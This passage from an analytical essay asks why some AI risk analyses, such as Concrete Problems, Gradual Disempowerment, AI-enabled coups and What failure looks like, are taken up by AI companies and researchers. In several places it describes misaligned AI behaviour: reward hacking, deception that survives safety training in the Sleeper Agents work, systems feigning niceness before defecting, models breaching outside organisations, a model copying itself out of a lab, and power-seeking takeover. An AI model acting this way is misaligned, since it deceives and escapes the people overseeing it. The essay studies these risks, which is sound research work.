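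A best-guess story also leaves out disruptions. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None is likely enough to include in the story, but the chance that at least one happens is about 66%. A scenario made of the most likely events will therefore tend to be smoother, and usually faster, than the future its authors expect.

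Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He told Sun that the probability of this exact scenario is "extremely small", and that the remedy is for more people to write different ones. The team held a contest to encourage that and got about 15 entries, mostly poor. He also argues that writing in such detail taught him things an essay would not have. In one war game, players had superhuman AIs design lie detectors that worked. Presidents could then check whether the other side was cheating on a treaty. One president also used the detectors to test his own officials' loyalty, which set off a coup.

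Dates at least make a scenario easier to check than most advocacy, and the team has invited sceptics to bet against it. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepted. He will pay $800 if *AI 2027* turns out by April 2028 to be as accurate as a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and will collect $100 if it doesn't. The bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure that *AI 2027* won't be that accurate.

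## Fit with what AI companies already research and sell

A vivid story can win readers, but an AI company uses an analysis only when its staff spend working hours on it. Their manager has a budget, a limited share of the company's computing power and a product to release. This favors ideas that the team can start on with its existing code and that might also improve the product over ideas that need new mathematics or a different economic system, even if the danger they describe is real.

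Even a sincere researcher with six months to reduce the risk would pick a problem that their tools can handle. Fit could also explain why the companies have done a lot of work on some dangers and almost none on others in the same books. An author's credentials or the date of publication can't explain that difference.

An analysis can fit a company in three ways. The problems it describes may suit methods the staff already use, working on them may improve a product, or the work may protect the company from regulation and blame.

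### Worries about superintelligence as ordinary engineering

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, fitted an old worry to existing methods. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, and the other two at Stanford and Berkeley. They mentioned the risk of superintelligent agents with badly specified goals, then set it aside, because such extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They wrote about accidents instead, using a robot that cleans offices to illustrate five problems:

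- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going round it.
- **Reward hacking:** developers reward the robot for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
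- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on each problem. For side effects, a programmer could subtract points according to how far the room has changed from its starting state. However, a robot trained this way would also try to stop anyone else from changing the room. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing would be better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box. The underlying worry is that a powerful machine will destroy whatever its goal leaves out, but a machine learning researcher could start work on this version of the problem the same week, without having an opinion about superintelligence.

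Eight years later, researchers mapping companies' safety work still used *Concrete Problems* as one of their main sources for dividing up the field, so it had clearly been taken up in research. It is less clear how much of the later work it caused. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had sizeable literatures in 2016, and companies would have wanted robots and chatbots that cope with unfamiliar situations anyway.

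### Better products and safer lawyers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of a safety method with commercial benefits. People compare pairs of outputs, a program learns to predict which one they would prefer, and developers train the AI system to produce outputs that the program rates highly. Christiano and Amodei, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, published an influential version with four colleagues in 2017. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made AI systems much more helpful. It turns a model that tends to continue the user's text into one that usually does what the user asked. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT.

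In a related method called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate addresses much the same worry, that people will struggle to supervise systems that know more than they do, but it was much further from use in a product. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that brought benefits sooner.

Evaluations are an example of safety research that can protect a company. The EU's AI law requires tests of the most capable general-purpose models, so a company that has developed its own tests can show them to regulators and may influence what regulators ask for. Delaney and colleagues warn that the company may also be tempted to make the tests easy.

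Fear of blame can also discourage research. A "model organism" of misalignment is a fairly simple AI system that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, much as biologists study mice to learn about people. A company that uses one to show that its models can deceive people gives legislators a reason to regulate it, and may find it harder to tell a court that it didn't know about the risk.

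### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had put on their websites, or whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 on making AI unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse, and sorted each into a single category. They judged whether reputation, regulation or usefulness gave companies a reason to work on each topic, and predicted which topics would grow.

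| Topic | Papers | What Delaney and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | No large decline |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | No large decline |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | No large decline |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | No large decline |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | Some growth |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods) | 2 | Continued neglect |
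| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Some growth |
| Model organisms | 1 | Continued neglect |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 | Continued neglect |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Some growth |

Four topics account for 69 of the 80 papers. Of these, human feedback has the clearest commercial benefit and the most papers. Two other topics fit this pattern less well. Interpretability has the second most papers, even though customers hardly notice the research and its benefits to products are indirect. There are only three papers on honesty, which would make products more reliable.

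Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be doing more work on honesty than they publish, because publishing the results would help competitors. That is plausible, but it means no count of papers can prove the explanation wrong, since a small number could mean either that a company doesn't care about a topic or that it cares enough to keep its results secret. The search also missed some relevant work, including DeepMind's research on how groups of AI agents cooperate.

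Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, included harms from products already in use and compared companies with universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at the same three companies, at Meta and Microsoft, and at six American universities. With help from a language model, they identified 1,178 as about safety or reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. They also searched all the papers for keywords about risky uses, such as medicine and finance, and about problems such as misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these.

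Strauss and colleagues put much of the blame on commercial incentives, since a company that studies how its chatbot misleads people is collecting evidence that those people's lawyers could use against it. But the figure for the universities, which had no chatbots to protect, was only 6%. Strauss and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't get data on how people use these products, which may explain why universities did only slightly better.

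The individual topics support the fit explanation better than the totals do. After adjusting for shared authorship, about 1.6% of the companies' papers concerned accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors, compared with 0.8% of the universities' papers. Misinformation was the subject of 0.5% of the companies' papers and 1.5% of the universities'. Hallucinations annoy paying customers, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people. However, there were only about 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation, and keyword searches miss papers that use different words.

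### Whether the predicted gaps have closed

Newer counts cover the whole field, so they are only indirect evidence about companies. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share about safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of the safety papers, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Silva presents these findings as a criticism of AI safety. They also suggest that many researchers well beyond the companies prefer problems that can be scored automatically.

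Safety by design still looks neglected. One branch of it, agent foundations, tries to define concepts such as agency and optimisation mathematically. In Silva's data, its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the rest of the field grew. The number of agent foundations papers stayed about the same, at roughly six in 2020 and eight in 2025. Companies aren't solely responsible for the neglect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had long championed agent foundations, also moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

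The other two predicted gaps also persist in conference papers. Among 2,328 safety papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, 45 were about interactions between AI systems and five were about model organisms. Control, which Delaney and colleagues thought might grow, had only nine.

However, companies publish much of their work outside conferences. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the long documents it releases with new models. The review also lists an OpenAI paper on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad output makes it misbehave much more widely. This is close to work on model organisms, so the prediction that companies would avoid that subject looks weaker than it did from the conference figures alone.

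The gap in research on products already in use seems to have lasted. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to thinking and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills. That is very few under any definition of "safety". *Brainrot* and Silva clearly define the term differently, since *Brainrot* counts about 12% of that year's papers as safety research, nearly twice Silva's share.

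### Promises that would cost money

Publishing papers on a risk requires fairly little commitment from an AI company. A promise to stop training is a stricter test of whether companies adopt only what suits them, because stopping improves no product and gives rivals time to catch up. If companies do adopt only what suits them, we would expect them to avoid such promises or drop them when keeping them would hurt the business.

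Several companies did make them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) documents how the wording changed.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever safety measures fall behind (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards (2023) | Halt development at the "critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but may adjust requirements if a rival releases a risky model without them (2025) |
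| Google DeepMind | "Would" put development or release on hold (2024) | "May" do so, then no commitment (by 2026) |
| Meta | Stop at the critical threshold | "Develop with mitigations" (April 2026) |

The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is hardly neutral, but readers can easily check the change in wording. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place.

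Anthropic's change matters most here because its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks and the company presents itself as unusually careful. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that strict precautions by one company could be counterproductive if its competitors carried on. If that is true, it was also true in 2023, when Anthropic promised to pause and its models were much further from being dangerous. A promise to pause doesn't restrict a company until one of its models gets close to the threshold, so the early frameworks are weaker evidence against the fit explanation than they seemed at the time.

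Both leading companies did stop some training later in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Anthropic had found that its own models had breached outside organisations during tests, and it reported pausing some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September.

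These pauses delayed valuable work, so companies don't only do what makes money in the short term. But the pauses are poor evidence that an analysis changed a decision, because a second attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. A company that believed Carlsmith's argument would probably have paused that August, but so would a company that was only afraid of being sued. A long and expensive pause before any incident would be much better evidence.

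### Authors who joined the companies

At the leading labs, the people who wrote the analyses often helped choose the research, whereas the fit explanation assumes that a company already had a research programme and then chose the analyses that matched it. Amodei went on to run Anthropic. Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, co-founded the company with him and has led its work on interpretability. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found, more than the other two companies combined. Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than any incentive that all AI companies share.

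Hubinger's career is an even clearer case, because his analysis of deceptive alignment didn't fit what Anthropic was selling, but Anthropic employed him. In 2024, five years after his paper on the subject and by then at Anthropic, he was first author of "Sleeper Agents", which reported that models trained to deceive generally went on deceiving after standard safety training. Companies have good commercial reasons to avoid this kind of research on model organisms.

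Strauss and colleagues, who are critical of this influence, also attribute the companies' priorities partly to ideas about existential risk, and trace both alignment research and evaluation work to those ideas. If they are right, much of the apparent fit between analyses and company research is a result of earlier uptake, and it would be a mistake to count it as a cause of uptake.

Comparing companies that sell similar products but have different histories can help separate the influence of founders from that of incentives. In the summer 2026 index, a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and the French company Mistral an F. Delaney and colleagues note that the top three were all founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI. This supports the idea that founders matter.

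But xAI also got an F. Its founder, Elon Musk, had long warned about AI, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so having a worried founder evidently isn't enough. It may matter more whether the people who wrote or studied the analyses get jobs with control over research budgets. This is only a guess based on a handful of companies, and better-funded companies can also afford to do more of what the panel rewards.

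### Extinction warnings as marketing

A more cynical explanation is that companies repeat warnings about extinction because these help them sell AI. Investors may conclude that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity could also make them rich. The warnings may also distract from the harm that the companies' products do now, and make the companies look like the responsible experts who should write the rules.

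Some evidence suggests that AI companies express concern more readily than they act on it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compares the money spent on them to a rounding error. Silva observes that most safety frameworks have thresholds for weapons and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, although Nvidia and Cohere cover discrimination in theirs. A threshold that a company expects to reach in a few years requires less of it today than one that its current chatbot might already have crossed.

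The claim that warnings attract investment has much less support. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) checked each premise of the objection separately. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused investment in generative AI, although the talk was growing while investment rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT more likely increased both. They didn't study how investors make decisions, and Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. Still, people who claim that warnings bring in money should be able to show some evidence of it.

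The companies' public statements also vary too much for a simple marketing explanation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, was publicly sceptical of speculative predictions about AI and wanted attention on current problems. The panel's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently downplayed the danger. Both companies were competing with OpenAI for much the same customers and engineers, so if extinction warnings were good advertising, they were passing up an easy advantage. Each company may have been appealing to a different audience, but then the marketing explanation would fit any statement a company made.

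People were warning about extinction from AI years before companies sold chatbots, and some have given up jobs to repeat the warning, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. It is hard to call that refusal a sales technique, although it may have helped the company's reputation and the dispute was not about extinction.

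Companies therefore probably didn't invent the warnings to sell products, though they can still benefit from repeating them, especially when a warning doesn't commit them to anything. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of these statements were conditional on well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time, on terms everyone could verify.

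## Whether one actor can do something about it

The seventh explanation is that people use an analysis that ends in a task for a named organisation, because somebody there can put the task in next year's plan and report when it is done. An analysis that blames competition among everybody could convince all its readers and still leave each of them with nothing to do. The same reasoning applies to a company that will pause only if its rivals pause. The company may be sincere, because if it stopped alone, it alone would lose ground, and the world might be hardly any safer while its competitors carried on.

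In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) wrote that he wasn't sure how to answer readers who couldn't make sense of a problem unless he also proposed a solution. He pointed out that bad things can happen even if nobody knows how to stop them. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks what robots can do, told CBS News that many people feel "very powerless" about gradual disempowerment because solving it would take a whole-of-society effort. These are only two people's impressions.

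### Ten firms and a delay

Suppose ten firms are each about to release a risky product. Delaying costs a firm $40 million but prevents $100 million of expected damage, which would have fallen equally on all ten. Each delay therefore saves every firm $10 million in expected damage.

| Rivals that delay | Result for a firm that delays | Result for a firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$30 million | $0 |
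| 4 | +$10 million | +$40 million |
| 9 | +$60 million | +$90 million |

If all ten delay, each is $60 million better off than if none of them had. But whatever its rivals do, a firm is $30 million better off not delaying, so a firm that considers only its own finances never delays. If each product damaged only the firm that made it, the firm would pay $40 million to avoid $100 million of damage, without needing to persuade anyone else. A fine of more than $30 million for releasing early would also make each firm delay, but somebody with authority over all ten would have to impose it.

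In some markets, one firm's delay achieves nothing, because a rival sells the same product to the same customers. Suppose the firms get the benefits only if all ten delay. A firm that delays alone now loses its full $40 million. But once nine have delayed, the tenth gains $60 million by joining them, so it has no reason to cheat. Each firm only needs to trust that the others will delay, but that trust is fragile. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players weren't sure where the threshold for catastrophe was, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. AI companies disagree about whether there is a threshold at all.

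The example explains why firms don't act on structural analyses, but reading one is much easier than acting on it. A journalist or an academic can use a structural analysis without delaying any product. If the seventh explanation is right, structural analyses should get about as much attention and research as other analyses but lead to fewer written commitments and changed decisions.

### Risks without a culprit

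Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) is an early source for the idea of structural risk. At the time, most people sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that both categories direct attention to the last cause in a chain, and to one person who could have prevented the harm by behaving differently. A structural analysis assumes that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

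A single company can sometimes reduce a risk that has structural causes. After the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Despite these pressures, Uber could have left the emergency braking on.

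Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted more social scientists and historians to work on AI, and more thought about shared norms and institutions. They did not assign either task to a particular organisation.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives its readers something to do. It describes 29 directions for technical research, sorted by how many people and how many AI systems each one involves. In "single/single delegation", one person or organisation relies on one AI system. In "multi/multi delegation", many people with different interests rely on many systems. The paper's central concept is prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and people would be unable to stop it.

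Even in ARCHES, 12 of the 29 directions concern one person and one system, and only four concern many people and many systems. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that humanity's survival is a difficult goal for any single researcher to pursue, because so many people have a stake in it. They quoted Jason Matheny's description of extinction risks as market failures, in which someone who invests in reducing the risk sees no perceptible benefit. The problem is the same as in the ten-firm example, but with eight billion people instead of ten firms.

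A year later, Critch told stories about what a failure involving many systems would look like. In the first, companies buy software that automates their managers. The most automated companies trade with one another too quickly for people to follow, and regulators can't audit them. Nobody can bring a legal case against them, because their goods are plentiful and cheap. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies. The companies keep producing until they use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

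Critch then changed the details, but the ending was always the same. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and governments try to keep up, but countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones and have to relax theirs. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going, and the straggler catches up. He concluded that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company wouldn't be enough, and might be harder than changing the conditions they all work under.

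Kulveit and colleagues set out a more general mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that societies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because societies can't function without them. AI could remove this second protection in three areas:

- **Economy:** About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is equivalent to about 70% of it. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If machines do the work, the wages dry up.
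- **Culture:** An ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs short of followers, which limits how harmful it can become. AI systems that create and spread ideas among themselves would remove that limit.
- **State:** Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Countries that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A country that lives on taxes from AI companies could go the same way.

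Repairing one of these areas can damage another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for that income, while it no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but gradually lose any say in where the economy is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

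Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring people's influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control, and studying how to align whole societies with human interests. These are reasonable aims, but a research director or a minister who accepted all of them would still have to work out which part was theirs to carry out.

### How far the structural analyses got

The structural analyses have received a fair amount of attention, mostly from people already interested in AI. By May 2024, Critch's 2021 essay had 271 points and 64 comments on the forum, which is a lot for the forum but a tiny audience by television standards. The Decoder's *Study warns* covered *Gradual Disempowerment* soon after it came out, and CBS News interviewed Kulveit in October 2026. That autumn, an OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, published *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture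 at Harvard. He thinks the technology industry's most common vision of the future is one where competition ends human primacy, though people usually voice it "in whispers". This too is one person's impression, but if he is right, the idea is better known inside the industry than public discussion suggests.

*AI 2027* received far more attention than any of this. The seventh explanation doesn't easily explain the difference in readership, because people lose very little by reading about a problem they can't solve. Format seems a more likely reason for it.

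The evidence of uptake in research is stronger. According to a comment under David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals included Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, draws directly on their work. *Why do we need social singularity?* discusses *Gradual Disempowerment*, which had appeared at ICML, as one of a new class of scenarios from several groups of researchers. But the continuity between ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't count as uptake, because Krueger co-wrote both.

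The most ambitious response came from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) noted that there were no widely accepted metrics for the loss of human decision-making, and proposed some based on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question regardless of what everyone else wants, and minimal if it needs all its members to do so. They suggested tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

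A committee of five officials that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, since any three members can settle a question, and all ten are made up of people. If AI systems replace two of the officials, only one of the ten is still entirely human. The committee still needs three of five votes, so somebody who checked only the size of the coalitions would miss the change. At the end point of the model, one minimal coalition decides everything.

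Moon and Boudreaux also recommended that researchers design tests of whether AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, could add the make-up of coalitions to the risks it measures. In a 2026 RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, which Homeland Security Newswire reprinted, Boudreaux suggested simpler warning signs, such as how often people override an AI recommendation and how long they have to decide.

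Boudreaux partly describes a weakness in these measures. An AI system can control a decision by choosing which options people see, and people can't override the exclusion of an option they have never heard of. A low override rate could also mean that the recommendations are good. Moon and Boudreaux offer a model and a way of monitoring, but they haven't measured how much influence people have lost.

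AI companies have also studied the part of the problem that arises in their own products. *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us* recounts how Anthropic researchers examined 1.5 million conversations for "situational disempowerment", in which a chatbot leads users to distorted beliefs or to actions that conflict with their own values. A company can investigate and reduce this without waiting for its competitors, but it has much less power over whether other companies replace their staff with AI.

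The structural argument has had an odd success in companies' written commitments. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI responded to the worry about racing with a promise that one company could make. In more recent policies, such as Anthropic's of February 2026, companies use the same worry to justify promising less. Mengesha describes an earlier proposal by Anthropic that would lower the required safeguards if another developer crossed a capability threshold without them. He approves of making commitments conditional on what others do, but points out that this one relaxes precautions instead of adding any. The companies may have reached these conclusions from their own experience of competition rather than from any of the four analyses.

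Governments have begun to write about related subjects. *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers failures in the interactions among AI agents. The overlap in subject doesn't establish that Critch or Kulveit influenced it.

No one knows whether any structural analysis has changed a decision. A hammer manufacturer who kept his workers after reading *Gradual Disempowerment* would leave no record of his reason, and neither would an official who quietly dropped a plan to automate a department.

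### The same danger with names attached

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is a useful comparison to *Gradual Disempowerment*. It came out less than three months later and starts from a similar observation. Anyone who seizes a country today needs soldiers, officials and workers, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group might not need their cooperation.

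Unlike the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, *AI-enabled coups*, a summary from Forethought, the institute where Davidson works, lists people who might seize power, including leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They could create an AI workforce loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into systems that others rely on, or keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

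The report also divides the safeguards between AI projects and governments. AI projects should enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several outside parties. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. A lab could begin such an audit without anyone else's agreement.

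If a named actor and a list of tasks were enough, the coups report should have been taken up clearly more than *Gradual Disempowerment*. Attention from people close to AI safety is the easiest effect to document. Davidson discussed the report in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), on the Future of Life Institute podcast, and with Wiblin (2025) in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. Readers also debated the argument in detail. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who tried such a coup would also make it easier for misaligned AI to take power, because they would have to trust their AI systems to carry it out. Companies may have adopted some of the safeguards, but they already had ordinary security reasons to look for hidden behaviour in their models. The comparison therefore gives the seventh explanation little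 support so far.

The explanation is also incomplete, because an actor who can reduce the danger must also want to. Some of the people who could carry out the safeguards are the people whose power the safeguards would limit. For example, a head of state planning a coup won't buy AI from several suppliers to make the coup harder.

Naming an actor can also mislead readers about what needs to be done. In the comments on Krueger's post, Rohin Shah observed that "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Krueger agreed that this was a reason to avoid the word, but worried that without it readers would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook their incentives to be less careful.

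### Vaguer, weaker or newer

Structural analyses may get less use partly because they are vague, which has nothing to do with who can act on them. Critch wanted to reduce competitive pressure to a "tolerable level" but conceded that someone still had to work out what that level was. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking figures that statisticians could at least try to measure, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but a government would still need to know what level should worry it. Thresholds for single models can be just as vague, though, as in OpenAI's framework.

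Vagueness and the lack of a responsible actor are hard to separate, because an author who can't say who should act usually can't say exactly what they should do. RAND's model may help separate them, because it makes one part of the worry more precise without making competition any easier to stop. If agencies start measuring human participation and set minimum levels, vagueness was probably a large part of the obstacle. But if researchers refine the metrics for years and nobody acts on them, the incentives in the ten-firm example look more important.

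Readers may also find the arguments less convincing, perhaps with good reason. An obvious objection to Critch's story is that an automated company could compete as hard as any other and still use its profits as its shareholders wanted. If every company's AI did what its owners intended, it is unclear when production would start to harm people. Critch can reply that it was never clear what the companies in his story were really aiming at, but then much of the danger comes from ordinary misalignment, which a lab can work on. The objection applies less to Kulveit and colleagues' version, because they think people could lose influence even if each system followed its instructions. But their version relies more on political assumptions, such as that people who could still vote would fail to protect themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that gradual scenarios also take uninterrupted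 progress in AI for granted.

Experts don't seem to dismiss this family of risks, though. Saeri and colleagues' panel was nearly as worried about centralised power as about weapons and cyberattacks. But the panel didn't estimate gradual disempowerment specifically, and centralised power would also include a coup by a few people.

A paper's newness explains the least about whether researchers take it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* is recent, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in the same year as Hubinger and Christiano, and ARCHES already listed the economic displacement of humans as a hazard in 2020. Researchers also don't seem to have been especially slow to respond to the newer paper. RAND published its model fifteen months after *Gradual Disempowerment*, while the CoinRun experiment came about two years after *Risks from Learned Optimization*. However, the CoinRun experiment produced results,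 which the RAND model hasn't yet done.

### Splitting a shared problem into separate jobs

Whether one actor can do something about a structural risk depends on which actor is reading the analysis. In the ten-firm example, a government can impose the fine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Everybody shared that problem, but governments knew which products to restrict, and only a limited number of companies made them. AI is harder to contain because nearly every employer could contribute to gradual disempowerment, and a government that restricts AI may fear ending up like the stricter countries in Critch's third story.

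Some partial remedies require less of each participant. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that companies should keep people involved at set points in their work, which she calls "strategic friction". A hospital or an AI developer could start doing this immediately. But if it makes the work slower and more expensive, the organization is in the same position as the manufacturer whose competitor has bought the robots. The practice is most likely to last where customers want a person involved or a regulator requires one.

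In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha looks for a role for individual organisations. He finds that the labs' safety frameworks are good at controlling what a single company releases, but contain little about what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if prevention failed. For example, the frameworks have no agreed response to an ambiguous situation such as a model copying itself out of a lab but then failing to improve itself. His argument rests mostly on the texts of the frameworks and on experience in other fields, rather than on measurements of how prepared anyone is.

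Mengesha's registry of emergency plans would cost companies money if they posted bonds, but he also describes a much smaller version. It needs a set of scenarios, some organisations willing to file plans, a body to review them, and regular exercises. One country could set it up without a treaty, and each lab would only have to write down what it would do and what it expected from the others. Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they had no intention of following. But a lab that doesn't know how its rivals would react in an emergency has little reason to act first, and reading their plans would at least give it some idea of what to expect.

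## Which explanation survives a comparison of cases

An analysis that gives one lab a job to do usually also gives its researchers something to test, and sometimes a way to improve a product. Nobody can tell from a single case which of these led people to take up the analysis. Comparing two documents that are mostly alike helps, because the features they share can't explain why one was taken up more than the other.

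### One essay, two catastrophes

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is within one blog post. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contains two stories about how AI could go wrong. The author, his employer and the date (17 March) are the same for both, and neither story includes a probability.

Part I of *What failure looks like* is about the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A campaigner can find out by trial and error which messages get Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether he should. Machine learning widens the gap because it is very good at trial and error. In the paper's scenario, police forces bring down reported crime, and end up suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Investors' advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but there may never be a day when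 everyone agrees that it has.

Part II describes training as a search in which developers try a huge number of ways for a system to behave and keep the ones that score well. A system that wants influence will score well, because pleasing its developers is a good way to get influence. If developers promote systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that isn't. Such systems make themselves useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves people unable to recover from many of them failing at once, and then they stop cooperating.

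Nobody seems to have counted how often other authors cite each half. Dozens of later forum posts link to the essay, but a link doesn't show which half the writer meant. Kulveit and colleagues, whose subject is much closer to Part I, quote a sentence from each half. Readers of LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, later voted on the best posts of the year. According to *2019 Review*, 88 people evaluated 116 posts, and the voters with the most standing on the site ranked Christiano's essay first and the introduction to *Risks from Learned Optimization* second. That introduction is about much the same danger as Part II, which may hint at what these voters cared about, but they voted on Christiano's essay as a whole.

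Inside companies, Part II seems to have been taken up more than Part I. Members of DeepMind's safety team reviewed ten threat models and summarised the results in *Clarifying AI X-risk* in November 2022. They grouped Part II with the analyses by Carlsmith and Cotra, in which a misaligned system seeks power. They grouped Part I with Critch's story, in which the harm comes from interactions between systems that people depend on and can't easily stop. The threat model the team found most likely belonged with Part II, and they admitted that they hadn't analysed interacting systems much.

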